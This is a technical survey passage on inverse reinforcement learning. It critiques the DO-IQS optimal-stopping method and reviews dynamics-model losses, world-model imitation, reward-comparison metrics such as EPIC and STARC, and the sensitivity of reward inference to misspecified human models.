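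Better evidence would narrow that range. The analyst could ask commuters how often they think cars slip, or observe them after telling them the true figure. Villin and colleagues propose choosing the dynamics for each new set of expert demonstrations to learn the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. At the bend, the most useful demonstration would be on a surface where cars cannot slip, because the Q gap would then equal the reward gap. This works only if the commuter knows that the surface has changed.

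## Updating the Q-function and the dynamics model in turn

SERD and BM-IRL both have to solve a planning problem during the joint fit, because every change to the reward or the dynamics changes the best policy. IQ-Learn avoids planning by searching over Q-functions, which give the policy directly. An analyst could therefore alternate between updating a Q-function and updating a dynamics model, and use the inverse Bellman equation to compute the reward from both. *DO-IQS* (Dynamics-Aware Offline Inverse Q-Learning for Optimal Stopping; Kuchko, March 2025) proposed this for problems in which the expert's only decision is when to stop.

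Kuchko argues that most IRL methods suffer from covariate shift and leave considerable uncertainty about the reward, and that updating a dynamics model along with the Q-function should reduce both. The first claim is reasonable, but the works cited give little support to the second. Kuchko cites GAIL and CLARE to show that a model reduces uncertainty, but GAIL learns no dynamics model, and CLARE fits one before learning the reward and then leaves it unchanged. For the alternating updates, Kuchko cites Offline ML-IRL and SERD. Offline ML-IRL also fits its model first, then alternates between updating the policy and the reward. Only SERD updates the dynamics together with the reward, and the expert in its experiments knew the true dynamics.

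Kuchko also says that GAIL recovers the true reward up to a constant. But if GAIL's learner matches the expert perfectly, the best possible classifier gives every state-action pair a probability of 50%. Its score is then the same everywhere, so it contains no information about the reward.

### Deciding when to stop

In an optimal stopping problem, an agent observes a changing process and chooses at each step whether to continue or to stop for good. Suppose the commuter decides every month whether to keep the car or sell it. Keeping it brings a continuation gain g(s), which is the benefit of using the car for a month. Selling it brings a stopping gain G(s), which is the resale price. Both depend on the state s, such as the car's age and mileage. The best achievable value is

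V(s) = max{ G(s), g(s) + γ E[V(s′)] }

and the stopping region is the set of states in which G(s) is at least as large as the other option.

Suppose the resale price is 10 this month, 9 next month and 8 the month after. Using the car is worth 2 this month and 1.5 next month, and γ is 0.9. If the commuter would sell in the third month anyway, keeping the car next month is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.7, which is less than the price of 9. Keeping it this month is worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, which is more than the price of 10. The commuter should therefore keep the car now and sell it next month.

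To apply IQ-Learn, Kuchko treats stopping as an action that leads to a "cemetery" state, where nothing more happens and the value is zero. The Q-value of stopping is then G(s).

Kuchko points out that many pairs of gains explain the same decisions but that the stopping region is unique, which is useful in safety applications. In the example, adding 1 to every resale price and 0.1 to every month's use changes none of the commuter's decisions. But the stopping region is equivalent to the expert's policy, so its uniqueness doesn't reduce reward ambiguity. We can also learn the region from the data only where the expert's paths go.

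Earlier work on stopping problems obtains a unique answer under stronger assumptions. In *An Inverse Optimal Stopping Problem for Diffusion Processes*, Kruse and Strack (2014) take a known one-dimensional random process and a known payoff, and ask what extra payment, depending only on time, would make a given stopping rule optimal. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, exactly one such payment exists, and they derive a formula for it. DO-IQS, by contrast, has to estimate the dynamics and both gains. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* returns a set of cost functions that fit the decisions, rather than a single one.

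### Few stops and no data beyond them

Each recorded path contains at most one decision to stop. If 70 owners kept their cars for an average of 50 months before selling them, only 70 of the 3,500 monthly decisions are sales. A classifier that always predicts "keep" would be right 98% of the time. Some parts of the stopping boundary may have almost no data, because few paths last long enough to reach them.

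The data are even sparser on the other side of the boundary. Each path ends when the expert stops, so the data don't include what would have happened if the expert had continued. A learner that keeps a car one month longer than the expert would enters a state the data may not contain. This is a simple form of covariate shift, and collecting more paths from the same expert would hardly help.

Kuchko addresses the shortage of stops by oversampling with SMOTE, a standard technique that creates artificial examples on the straight line between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours with the same label. Kuchko uses 12 neighbours. A variant, CS-SMOTE, gives the artificial examples a confidence weight that starts at 0.99 and shrinks by 5% every epoch. After 50 epochs the weight is 0.08, so the artificial examples mainly influence early training.

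Oversampling assumes that the points between two stopping states are also stopping states. This fails if the expert stops when it reaches a distance of 2 from the origin of a plane. The expert would stop at (2, 0) and (0, 2), but it would continue at the point halfway between them, (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Interpolating only between near neighbours makes such errors smaller, and Kuchko lists a correction for them as future work.

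### The training loop

Before training, the algorithm joins all the paths into one long list and pairs each state with the next. After a stop, it replaces the next state with a vector of zeros that represents the cemetery. Otherwise, the month of one car's sale would be paired with the first month of the next car's record.

1. Initialise three networks: a Q-function, a dynamics model P̂ and a continuation gain g_φ.
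2. In each epoch, draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s′), along with the earlier states on each path.
3. Apply g_φ to every state in each history, and add up the discounted results. The total up to the present state is y, the total up to the previous state is y⁻, and the total up to the next state is y′.
4. Attach the totals to the states, giving s̃ = (s, y) and s̃′ = (s′, y′). Run P̂ and Q on these larger states.
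5. Compute a continuation gain from the inverse Bellman equation:

g(s̃) = Q(s̃, continue) − γ Σ P̂(s̃′|s̃, continue) V(s̃′) − y⁻

6. Update P̂ with a dynamics loss, Q with IQ-Learn's objective, and g_φ so that its output moves closer to the gain from step 5. To save time, update g_φ only at the current state and not at every state in the history.

Kuchko describes the method as updating Q to fit the current dynamics model P̂ and then updating P̂ to fit the new Q. The pseudocode instead updates all three networks once per batch, and its notation gives Q and P̂ the same weights θ. If they share weights, every update to one also changes the other. Kuchko calls the Q update conservative, but unlike CLARE and Offline ML-IRL, the algorithm does not penalize uncertain state-action pairs.

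The reason for tracking y is also questionable. Kuchko argues that the decision to stop depends on all the gains collected so far, and writes a stopping rule that adds past gains to the value of continuing but not to the value of stopping. In the ordinary problem, the agent keeps past gains either way, so they cancel. Suppose the commuter has had 20 units of use from the car. Next month, under this rule, the commuter would compare a price of 9 with 20 + 8.7 = 28.7 (ignoring discounting) and keep the car, even though selling is better.

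Subtracting y⁻ in step 5 also implies that the reward for continuing is the whole running total. Three steps with a gain of 1 each would give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6 instead of 3. A running total makes more sense when the past affects what happens next, as when damage builds up in an engine.

After training, the algorithm classifies a state as a stopping state if Q(s, stop) ≥ Q(s, continue). This comparison doesn't use P̂, so the dynamics model can improve the recovered region only by improving Q during training.

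### How an error in the model changes the reward

For a fixed Q-function, the inverse Bellman equation gives a reward r with the true dynamics P and a reward r̂ with the model P̂. Subtracting r from r̂ cancels the Q-values and leaves

r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = −γ Σ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) V(s′)

Suppose the model's slip probability at the wet bend is 0.15 instead of the true 0.1. A skid has a value of −10 and the open road 0, so the model's expected next value is 0.5 too low. The estimated reward for holding speed is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 too high. Because the model's slip probability is too high, the analyst overestimates how much a commuter who sometimes holds speed likes doing so.

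Kuchko gives this expression with the opposite sign. He defines the Bellman error as Q(s,a) − r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], but the inverse Bellman equation elsewhere in the paper requires a minus before the last term. He therefore concludes that replacing P with P̂ changes the error by +γ Σ(P̂ − P)V, when the correct change is −γ Σ(P̂ − P)V. Step 5 of the algorithm uses the right sign, so the mistake affects the explanation but not the computed gains.

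The size of the reward error is at most γ times the total variation distance between P and P̂, times the difference between the highest and lowest next-state values. At the bend this bound is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, which equals the actual error. If all the possible next states have the same value, errors in their probabilities don't affect the reward. The stopping gain also has no error of this kind, because stopping always leads to the cemetery, so the analyst doesn't need a model to predict the next state.

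### Training the model on errors that matter

The formula suggests that the analyst should care about an error in the dynamics only to the extent that it changes the expected next value. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar case for ordinary reinforcement learning. They argue that maximum likelihood is overkill, because it tries to model every detail of the next state regardless of its effect on decisions. Their value-aware loss is

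L(P̂) = E[ max over V in 𝒱 of ( Σ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) V(s′) )² ]

where the average is over the data and 𝒱 is a set of candidate value functions. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based* (2021) illustrates the difference with two next states of equal value. Maximum likelihood penalises a model for predicting one when the other occurred, but a value-aware loss does not.

The set 𝒱 is needed because nobody knows the right value function while training the model. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if 𝒱 contains every function that changes by at most C per unit of distance between states, the worst-case squared error at each state-action pair is C²W². Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn the model's next-state distribution into the true one. In IRL this limits the reward error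 to γCW. If the model always predicts a car's position 0.2 metres too far to the left, V changes by at most 2 per metre, and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.9 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.36.

A later version of the method uses only the current value function instead of the worst one in a set. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes each round as updating the value function using the model, then training the model with the loss for the latest value function. This is the closest precedent for Kuchko's proposal. With a fixed V, the loss is the squared reward error divided by γ², so it seems ideal for IRL.

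The value-aware loss helps most when the model is too simple to fit all the data. Suppose a model has to use one slip probability for two bends with equal amounts of data. At a cliff bend, cars slip 10% of the time and a skid carries a penalty of 10. At a field bend, they slip 30% of the time and the penalty is 1. Maximum likelihood gives a slip probability of 0.2, with a reward error of 0.9 at the cliff and 0.09 at the field. The value-aware loss gives a slip probability of 0.102, which reduces the error to 0.02 at the cliff but raises it to 0.18 at the field.

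A model flexible enough to represent each bend separately gains much less from a value-aware loss. With 10 slips in 100 recorded tries, it learns a slip probability of 0.1 under either loss. Both losses are averages over recorded transitions, so neither provides any information about an action missing from the data. A value-aware loss therefore reduces errors in familiar states but has no direct effect on errors in the unfamiliar states that covariate shift leads to.

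Another problem in IRL is that demonstrations do not determine V. If early training swapped the costs of the two skids, the value-aware slip probability would be 0.298. Once the analyst corrected the costs, this model would give a reward error of 1.78 at the cliff, twice the error with maximum likelihood. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use observed rewards to correct V over time, but IRL has none, so which bend is modelled more accurately may depend on an arbitrary choice among rewards compatible with the demonstrations.

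### A Bellman error that is always zero

Kuchko says that the dynamics loss should minimise the Bellman error but leaves the exact loss open. This can't work if the reward comes from the inverse Bellman equation with the same model. Substituting r̂ into the Bellman error gives

Q(s,a) − r̂(s,a) − γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) = 0

for every P̂. At the bend, suppose Q(safe) is 0 and Q(risky) is −2.197. A slip probability of 0.1 gives a reward of −1.297 for holding speed, and a probability of 0.5 gives 2.303. Both have a Bellman error of exactly zero, so minimising this error gives no reason to prefer one model to the other.

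Freezing the reward while updating the model doesn't solve the problem. If the old slip probability was 0.15, the frozen reward for holding speed is −2.197 + 9 × 0.15 = −0.847. The new model has zero error only if its slip probability is also 0.15, so the update reproduces the old mistake. If Q changed in the meantime, the model's slip probability would change to offset it, whether or not cars had slipped more often.

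The squared reward penalty in IQ-Learn depends on P̂, and researchers have interpreted it as a squared Bellman error with a fixed target reward. But it doesn't measure the model's accuracy. At the bend, the penalty on the reward for holding speed is smallest when −2.197 + 9p = 0, or p = 0.244. Training the model on this penalty would push p towards that value, which implies that the commuter has no preference about speed, whatever the recorded slips show. The rest of IQ-Learn's objective favours high rewards for the expert's actions, and a model can raise those rewards by predicting bad outcomes after the actions.

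The evidence about the dynamics therefore has to come from observed transitions, unless the analyst puts some restriction on the reward. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) describes the iterative method as comparing the model's expected value with values at next states sampled from the environment. At the bend, for a fixed V, this means minimising the average of

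( E_P̂[V(s′)] − V(s′_observed) )²

With 10 slips in 100 tries, this gives p = 0.1. GLADIUS uses the same regression to train ζ.

Updating V to reduce the dynamics model's loss would be a mistake, because a V that is zero everywhere makes that loss zero. An algorithm that alternates between updating Q and updating the model should train Q on the expert's choices and hold V fixed during the model step.

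### Predicting a single next state

In Kuchko's implementation, the dynamics model predicts a single next state rather than a distribution. Kuchko calls this a naive approach, chosen to show that even a simple model helps. As a result, step 5 uses the value of the predicted state instead of the average value over possible next states. This is the same error that gave the wrong reward for the car drifting out of its lane.

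This is a serious limitation in the paper's own simulation, in which a point moves randomly around a plane by Brownian motion. The best prediction of the point's next position under squared error is its current position, so a perfectly trained network of this kind would predict that the point never moves.

The stopping gain in the simulation is the squared distance from the origin, and each step lasts 1/50 of a time unit. In a standard Brownian motion, one step raises the expected squared distance by 0.04. Suppose the point is at a distance of 1 and continuing has no gain of its own. Stopping now gives a gain of 1, while stopping one step later is worth 0.99 × 1.04 = 1.03 on average, so waiting is better. The single-state model leaves out the randomness that makes waiting better, so in that model the point stays where it is and waiting is worth only 0.99.

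DO-IQS doesn't plan with this model, so the error would not necessarily make it stop too early, but it would make the gain wrong. Where continuing is clearly better, V(s) is close to Q(s, continue), so step 5 without the running total gives a continuation gain of about (1 − γ)V(s), or about 1% of the state's value, when the true gain is zero.

### Kuchko's experiments

Kuchko simulated 100 paths of Brownian motion, using 30 for validation and model selection and another 30 for testing. The expert's stopping times came from backward induction, which works out the best decision at the last step and then at each earlier one. In one version, the expert considered only the stopping gain, and in the other it also considered a cumulative continuation gain, which rose by 0.1 for each step inside a circle of radius 1 and fell by 8 for each step outside it.

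The other tests used Microsoft's Azure predictive maintenance data and NASA's records of turbofan engine failures. Kuchko set the "expert's" stopping time at or close to each failure, so these tests measure how well the method learns to stop before a breakdown. They can't test whether it recovers an expert's preferences, because nobody made the stopping decisions.

The main score was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of stopping states and the share of continuing states that the method classifies correctly. In the car example, always predicting "keep" would score 50% on balanced accuracy and 98% on ordinary accuracy. Kuchko also reported how often a method missed the event and how much time remained when it stopped. Each model trained for 250 epochs with five random seeds, and the scores are medians over the seeds.

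| Data | Source of the stopping times | Result for DO-IQS |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian motion, stopping gain only | Backward induction | Marginal improvement |
| Brownian motion, both gains | Backward induction | Noticeable improvement |
| Azure maintenance | Recorded failures | Included in the comparison |
| NASA turbofan | Recorded failures | Omitted because of poor performance |

On the real data, Kuchko found that the proposed methods, including the oversampling variants, did as well as or better than an earlier method based on survival analysis. On the turbofan data, this result can't be due to DO-IQS. Kuchko also omitted all results for plain IQ-Learn because it performed poorly. Without this natural baseline, it is hard to tell how much any of the additions helped.

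Kuchko's clearest claim is that oversampling substantially improved IQ-Learn even on the real data. This is plausible, since oversampling addresses the shortage of stops. An artificial stopping point also needs no invented dynamics, because its next state is always the cemetery.

The evidence for the dynamics model is weaker. DO-IQS combines the model with the running total of past gains, so either one could explain a better score than a method with neither. The point moves the same way in both simulations, and only the gains differ. If the model were the main source of improvement, DO-IQS should have helped about as much in the first simulation as in the second. It helped noticeably only when the expert's decisions involved the running total, which suggests that the total mattered more than the model. However, changing the gains also moves the stopping boundary and changes how many examples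 lie near it, which could explain some of the difference.

None of the experiments measured uncertainty about the reward. The error bars show how much the classification scores vary between random seeds, but two runs can agree on where to stop and still give quite different gains. Kuchko knew the true gains in the Brownian simulations but evaluated the stopping region instead, reasoning that only the stopping region is unique. The experiments also didn't include a two-stage version that fitted the same dynamics model first and then held it fixed, so they don't show that updating the model and Q in turn is better.

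### Inverse Q-learning with a world model

*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2024), later published at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, provides stronger evidence that inverse Q-learning and a dynamics model can work well together. Unlike DO-IQS, its method, IQ-MPC, collects new transitions from the environment as it trains. A 2016 extension of GAIL called MAIL had already added a learned dynamics model to adversarial imitation.

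IQ-MPC uses an encoder h to turn each observation into a shorter vector z, called a latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state, and a Q-function evaluates actions from it. The method trains all three together by minimising

20 × [ squared error in predicting h(s′) ] + 0.1 × [ IQ-Learn's loss ]

over sequences of a few steps. The first term compares the model's predictions with what actually happened next, so the model can't satisfy the objective just by adjusting the implied reward. Q also affects the model, because IQ-Learn's loss evaluates Q at latent states that the dynamics network predicted.

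If the encoder turned every observation into the same vector, the next latent state would be trivial to predict and the first term would be zero, but Q could not distinguish a state in which the expert grips an object from one in which the expert lets go. Letting Q shape the model helps prevent this, because IQ-Learn's loss pushes the encoder to keep the differences that matter for the expert's choices.

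To act, IQ-MPC simulates sequences of three actions in the latent model, computes a reward for each step as Q(z,a) − γV(z′), and improves the sequences that score well. It carries out the first action, records the result and plans again. Each round therefore addresses covariate shift by adding transitions from states the learner reaches, which refitting a fixed dataset cannot do.

On a task where a simulated hand holds an object, IQ-MPC succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 0% for IQ-Learn and 13% for HyPE. On a harder pen-twirling task, it succeeded 73% of the time and the other two never succeeded. IQ-MPC needed only five demonstrations to reach expert performance at holding the object, though it learned more slowly than with a hundred.

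Li and colleagues also measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards on four movement tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

| Method | Quadruped Run | Walker Run | Hopper Hop | Cheetah Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-MPC | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The correlations test the reward itself, which Kuchko's experiments do not. They don't show how much of the improvement came from updating the model and Q together, because IQ-MPC also adds planning and a different network design, and none of the experiments that removed or varied parts of it trained the dynamics separately. IQ-MPC predicts a single next latent state, so it suits environments with little randomness. Its performance fell only slightly when Li and colleagues added random disturbances with a probability of 1% or 2%.

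A high correlation also leaves some errors undetected, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, and the result depends on which states the test includes. For Cheetah Run, Li and colleagues plotted the recovered rewards along five trajectories from the trained learner, which behaved much like the expert. The recovered rewards varied more where the true reward was high. Li and colleagues suggest this is because several rewards explain the expert's behaviour equally well.

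Later work that combines imitation with world models learned online includes *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) and *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026). An analyst with only a fixed record cannot collect data online. The analyst could still use IQ-MPC's heavily weighted prediction loss, but would have no new transitions to correct the model in states the expert never visited.

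## Testing a learned reward in states the expert seldom visits

Most of the scores so far come from states near the expert's path. DO-IQS's balanced accuracy covers only recorded states, and CLARE's scores are returns from the environment that produced the data. The tests below, ordered from weakest to strongest, check whether a reward holds up elsewhere.

### Predicting held-out choices

The easiest test is to set aside some of the expert's decisions and check how much probability the fitted model gives them. This requires neither a simulator nor the true reward. A bad score clearly indicates a problem, but a good score is weak evidence about the reward. For example, the three analysts who valued a skid at 0, −10 and −60 would all get the same score, because they predict the same 90/10 split at the wet bend.

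Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give an example in which this test picks the wrong reward. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error in how it links the work to the goal can bring its accuracy below 99%.

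They suggest focusing on the predictions that depend most on the reward. For the commuter, this means scoring predictions for the wet bends separately from those for the open road, where almost any reward predicts the same driving.

### What a correlation of 0.99 measures

Experimenters know the true reward on a benchmark, so they can compare the learned reward with it. Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn on 10 demonstrations of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two rewards. The correlation was 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, which gives the expert's transitions a reward of 1 and the learner's a reward of 0. IQ-Learn's correlations on other tasks were 0.99 for CartPole, 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for Pong.

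The Hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes, so errors within an episode can cancel. Episodes also end when the robot falls. If some are much shorter than others, even a reward that is the same at every step will have totals that correlate well with the true totals.

A high correlation between learned and true totals can also hide a serious error in a rare state. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right on ordinary driving but gives a skid +10 instead of −10. The commuter skids on 1% of wet mornings, and the reward from the rest of each drive varies independently of skidding, with a standard deviation of 10. The learned and true totals then have a correlation of 0.98 across the commuter's own drives, but only 0.60 across a set of drives in which half include a skid.

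The 0.99, like IQ-MPC's correlations, means little until we know which states the test episodes visited. Episodes from an expert, or from a learner that copies one well, contain few of the states where covariate shift causes errors. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested a similar measure based on correlations between episode totals and found it highly sensitive to the choice of test transitions.

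### Training a policy on the reward

A stronger test is to train a new policy on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it receives. The policy chooses which states to visit, so it tends to find those where the learned reward is too high. If the learned reward gave +10 for skidding, the error would show up quickly because the policy would skid whenever it could.

Gleave and colleagues point out that this test can mislead whether the policy does badly or well. If it does badly, the training algorithm may be at fault rather than the reward. If it does well, the reward may still be wrong about states the policy did not visit. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The learner correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

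### Changing the start state or the dynamics

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn outside the expert's usual states by moving the starting point in LunarLander from the top centre of the screen to the top left, while the demonstrations still began in the centre. The offline version never recovered, and its lander usually flew off the screen. The online version learned to move across to the centre and then land as the expert did. Applying the reward penalty to the learner's states as well as the expert's helped in this test, which also constrained the reward in states outside the demonstrations.

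Another experiment used a simulated arm that has to reach a target in a new position each episode. The expert scores about 990 on this task. With 20 demonstrations, the offline version scored 325 and the online version 735. With 50, the online version reached 926. These results show that practice in the changed task helps, but they don't test the learned reward on its own, because the online learner kept updating its Q-function as it practised. A cleaner test would freeze the reward before changing the task.

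Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, worked out how much a learner can lose when the expert's dynamics differ from its own. Their learner knows only how often the expert visited each state, and it looks for a policy that reproduces those frequencies in its own environment. Compared with a learner whose expert faced the same dynamics as it does, its loss is at most

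γ R_max d / (1−γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d is twice the largest total variation distance between the two environments' next-state probabilities for any state-action pair.

The bound also applies to a learner that matches the expert inside a learned dynamics model, so it indicates how accurate the model must be. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires d below 0.011. For an action with two outcomes, such as skidding or not, the model's probability for each outcome must be off by less than 0.0056.

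The paper's worked example shows how the loss arises. A good action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and a bad action leads to a bad state, which gives −1. In the expert's environment, the good action fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state, so the expert sometimes ends up there despite always choosing the good action. In the learner's environment, the good action never fails, so the learner must choose the bad action 10% of the time to match how often the expert reaches each state. With γ = 0.9, the learner loses 1.8 out of a possible 9, while the upper bound on the loss is 18.

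To fix this, they train the learner against an opponent that takes control with probability 1−α and makes the worst available move. If the opponent acts 10% of the time in this example, it accounts for all of the expert's bad outcomes, and the learner can always choose the good action. The loss is then zero after deployment, when there is no opponent.

In experiments on five kinds of grid, ordinary IRL got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. The robust version did slightly worse than ordinary IRL in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise. The main results use the best of four opponent strengths for each environment. Someone without the true reward would have to choose the strength from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

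*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* found similar gains in May 2026 with a model pretrained on many behaviours. Its robust versions did much better than the standard one under changed dynamics and remained competitive when nothing changed. The paper also shows why worst-case planning can become too cautious. If next-state probabilities can shift by a total variation distance of ε, the expert's state frequencies shift by at most γε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 4.95, but total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing. One version of the method reduces this problem by considering only frequencies that the expert could produce under some dynamics.

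### Comparing two rewards directly

Gleave and colleagues compare rewards without training any policy. Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. Two rewards can differ by a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and still have the same optimal policies under any dynamics, so EPIC first removes such terms by replacing each reward R with

R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

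where S, A and S′ are independent draws from chosen distributions of states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC is better suited to unfamiliar states than the other tests because the analyst can choose transitions that the expert seldom or never made. But the formula pairs states at random, so it also evaluates the reward on transitions that can't happen, such as a car jumping from one town to another, where a neural network's output is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) uses the known dynamics to avoid evaluating rewards so far from their training data. Its distance measure predicted policy performance well, as long as the dynamics did not change much between testing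 and deployment.

*STARC* (2023) introduced distances for which a small value is necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly, whereas EPIC guarantees only sufficiency. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that any distance with this property must be zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. STARC distances range from 0 to 1, but almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.4 does not indicate close agreement.

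How a reward ranks policies depends on the dynamics, so whoever computes the STARC distance has to choose which dynamics to use. The distance between the rewards of the analysts who valued a skid at −10 and −60 is zero on the old road but positive on the resurfaced bend. The distance is useful when it is computed with the dynamics of the road where the learner will drive.

All of these distances compare a learned reward with the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at it. As with ensembles, this helps only if the methods make different mistakes.

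### How a small average error can produce a bad policy

Suppose a learned reward has an average absolute error of 0.01 over the test data. If one state-action pair makes up a thousandth of the data, all of the error could come from that pair, and its reward could be too high by 10. A learner that can reach the pair repeatedly will do so. More data from the same source lowers the average error, but as long as the average is above zero, the reward for a rare enough pair can still be wrong by enough to change the best policy.

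Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the harm. Regret is the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. It is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1−γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest ratio, at any time step, between how often either optimal policy makes a transition and how often that transition occurs in the test distribution. If the learner spends half its time on transitions that make up a thousandth of the test data, K is at least 500. If it makes a transition that the test data lack, there is no bound at all.

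The bound on regret is loose even in the best case, K = 1. A correlation of 0.99 between adjusted rewards gives an EPIC distance of 0.071. With ‖R‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is then 11.3, which is more than the discounted return of a policy that earns 1 at every step. Testing on uniformly sampled transitions guarantees a finite K, but K can be as large as 40,000 in a problem with 100 states and 4 actions.

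Researchers have found the same problem in language models trained with rewards learned from human preferences. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that ordinary prediction error is the wrong measure for these reward models, because training multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward. For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.001 and its reward is too high by 10, training multiplies that probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the other rewards are all zero, the answer's probability rises to 96% after normalization.

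*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. An IRL analyst could weight demonstrations the same way, but this would add no evidence about actions missing from the data.

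### When the model of the expert is wrong

Every IRL method also assumes something about how the expert turns preferences into choices. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate that assumption has to be.

They first prove that, for any dataset with continuous actions, there is a possible human whose choice probabilities are almost the same as the assumed model's in every state, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They construct this human by changing the model's probabilities only in a tiny window around each recorded action. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter θ is higher for people who prefer larger numbers. An analyst who sees the choice 0.9 would infer a θ near 1. But the person might have a θ below 0.001 and a fixation on numbers extremely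 close to 0.9, which the analyst's model leaves out.

Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and prove a reassuring result under an extra assumption. If the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, then on average

(error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) × KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)

where c measures the strength of the concavity, and the KL divergence is an average over the states the person visits. Improving the model of the person therefore tightens the limit on the reward error.

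The guarantee is weakest for actions the expert avoids, because the constant c is small when an action is rare. With two actions and the reward gap as the only unknown, c can't exceed the product of the two choice probabilities. If the commuter slows down 90% of the time, c is at most 0.09 and the multiplier 2/c is at least 22. At 99.9%, the multiplier is at least 2,000.

A small divergence between models can accompany a substantial error in the estimated reward. For the commuter who believes the slip probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the KL divergence from the assumed model is only 0.022 on wet mornings, but an analyst who sees only those mornings estimates a reward gap of 2.197 instead of 1.297.

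The strong concavity assumption also rules out most realistic rewards. If two settings of the reward weights predict the same action probabilities in some state, strong concavity would require every action to be more probable at the midpoint between them. This is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one. With two actions, such settings always exist when the reward has more than one unknown weight.

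Each experiment had one unknown, either the reward for reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad. In grids, the simulated people underestimated randomness or the importance of the future. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the thrusters or were still learning to play. Another experiment used a policy cloned from the play of 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In every case, the reward error shrank as the assumed model of the person approached the true one, and small modelling errors never produced terrible rewards.

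Steinhardt and Evans are less hopeful. In one of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes she is close to optimal assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for people overvaluing the near future never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

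The two positions are compatible. Hong and colleagues' bound depends on how far the assumed model, given the true reward, is from the person's actual behaviour. An analyst can't calculate this distance and sees only how well the fitted model predicts choices. The boring-task example shows that a model with a very wrong reward can still fit well. Hong and colleagues' optimism is reasonable for a narrow task with one or two unknowns, but Steinhardt and Evans are a better guide to inferring a person's values in general. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies the same question using a STARC distance instead of the distance between parameters, so it measures reward errors by how they change the ranking of policies.

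### Asking for demonstrations

When a test shows that the reward is wrong or uncertain somewhere, the most direct remedy is to observe the expert there. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can take few demonstrations if the learner designs the tasks. In each task, the person can stay in a state or leave for a reference state with a reward of zero. The learner adds a known amount, positive or negative, to the state's reward. If the person stays, the total must be at least zero. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards, so seven demonstrations are enough to find a reward between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. One demonstration can cover every state, because the person's policy specifies what to do in each.

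If the learner can't choose its tasks, it proposes a policy for each one and the person gives a demonstration only when the policy is worse than the best by more than ε. With d unknown reward weights, the number of such mistakes is at most

2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε)

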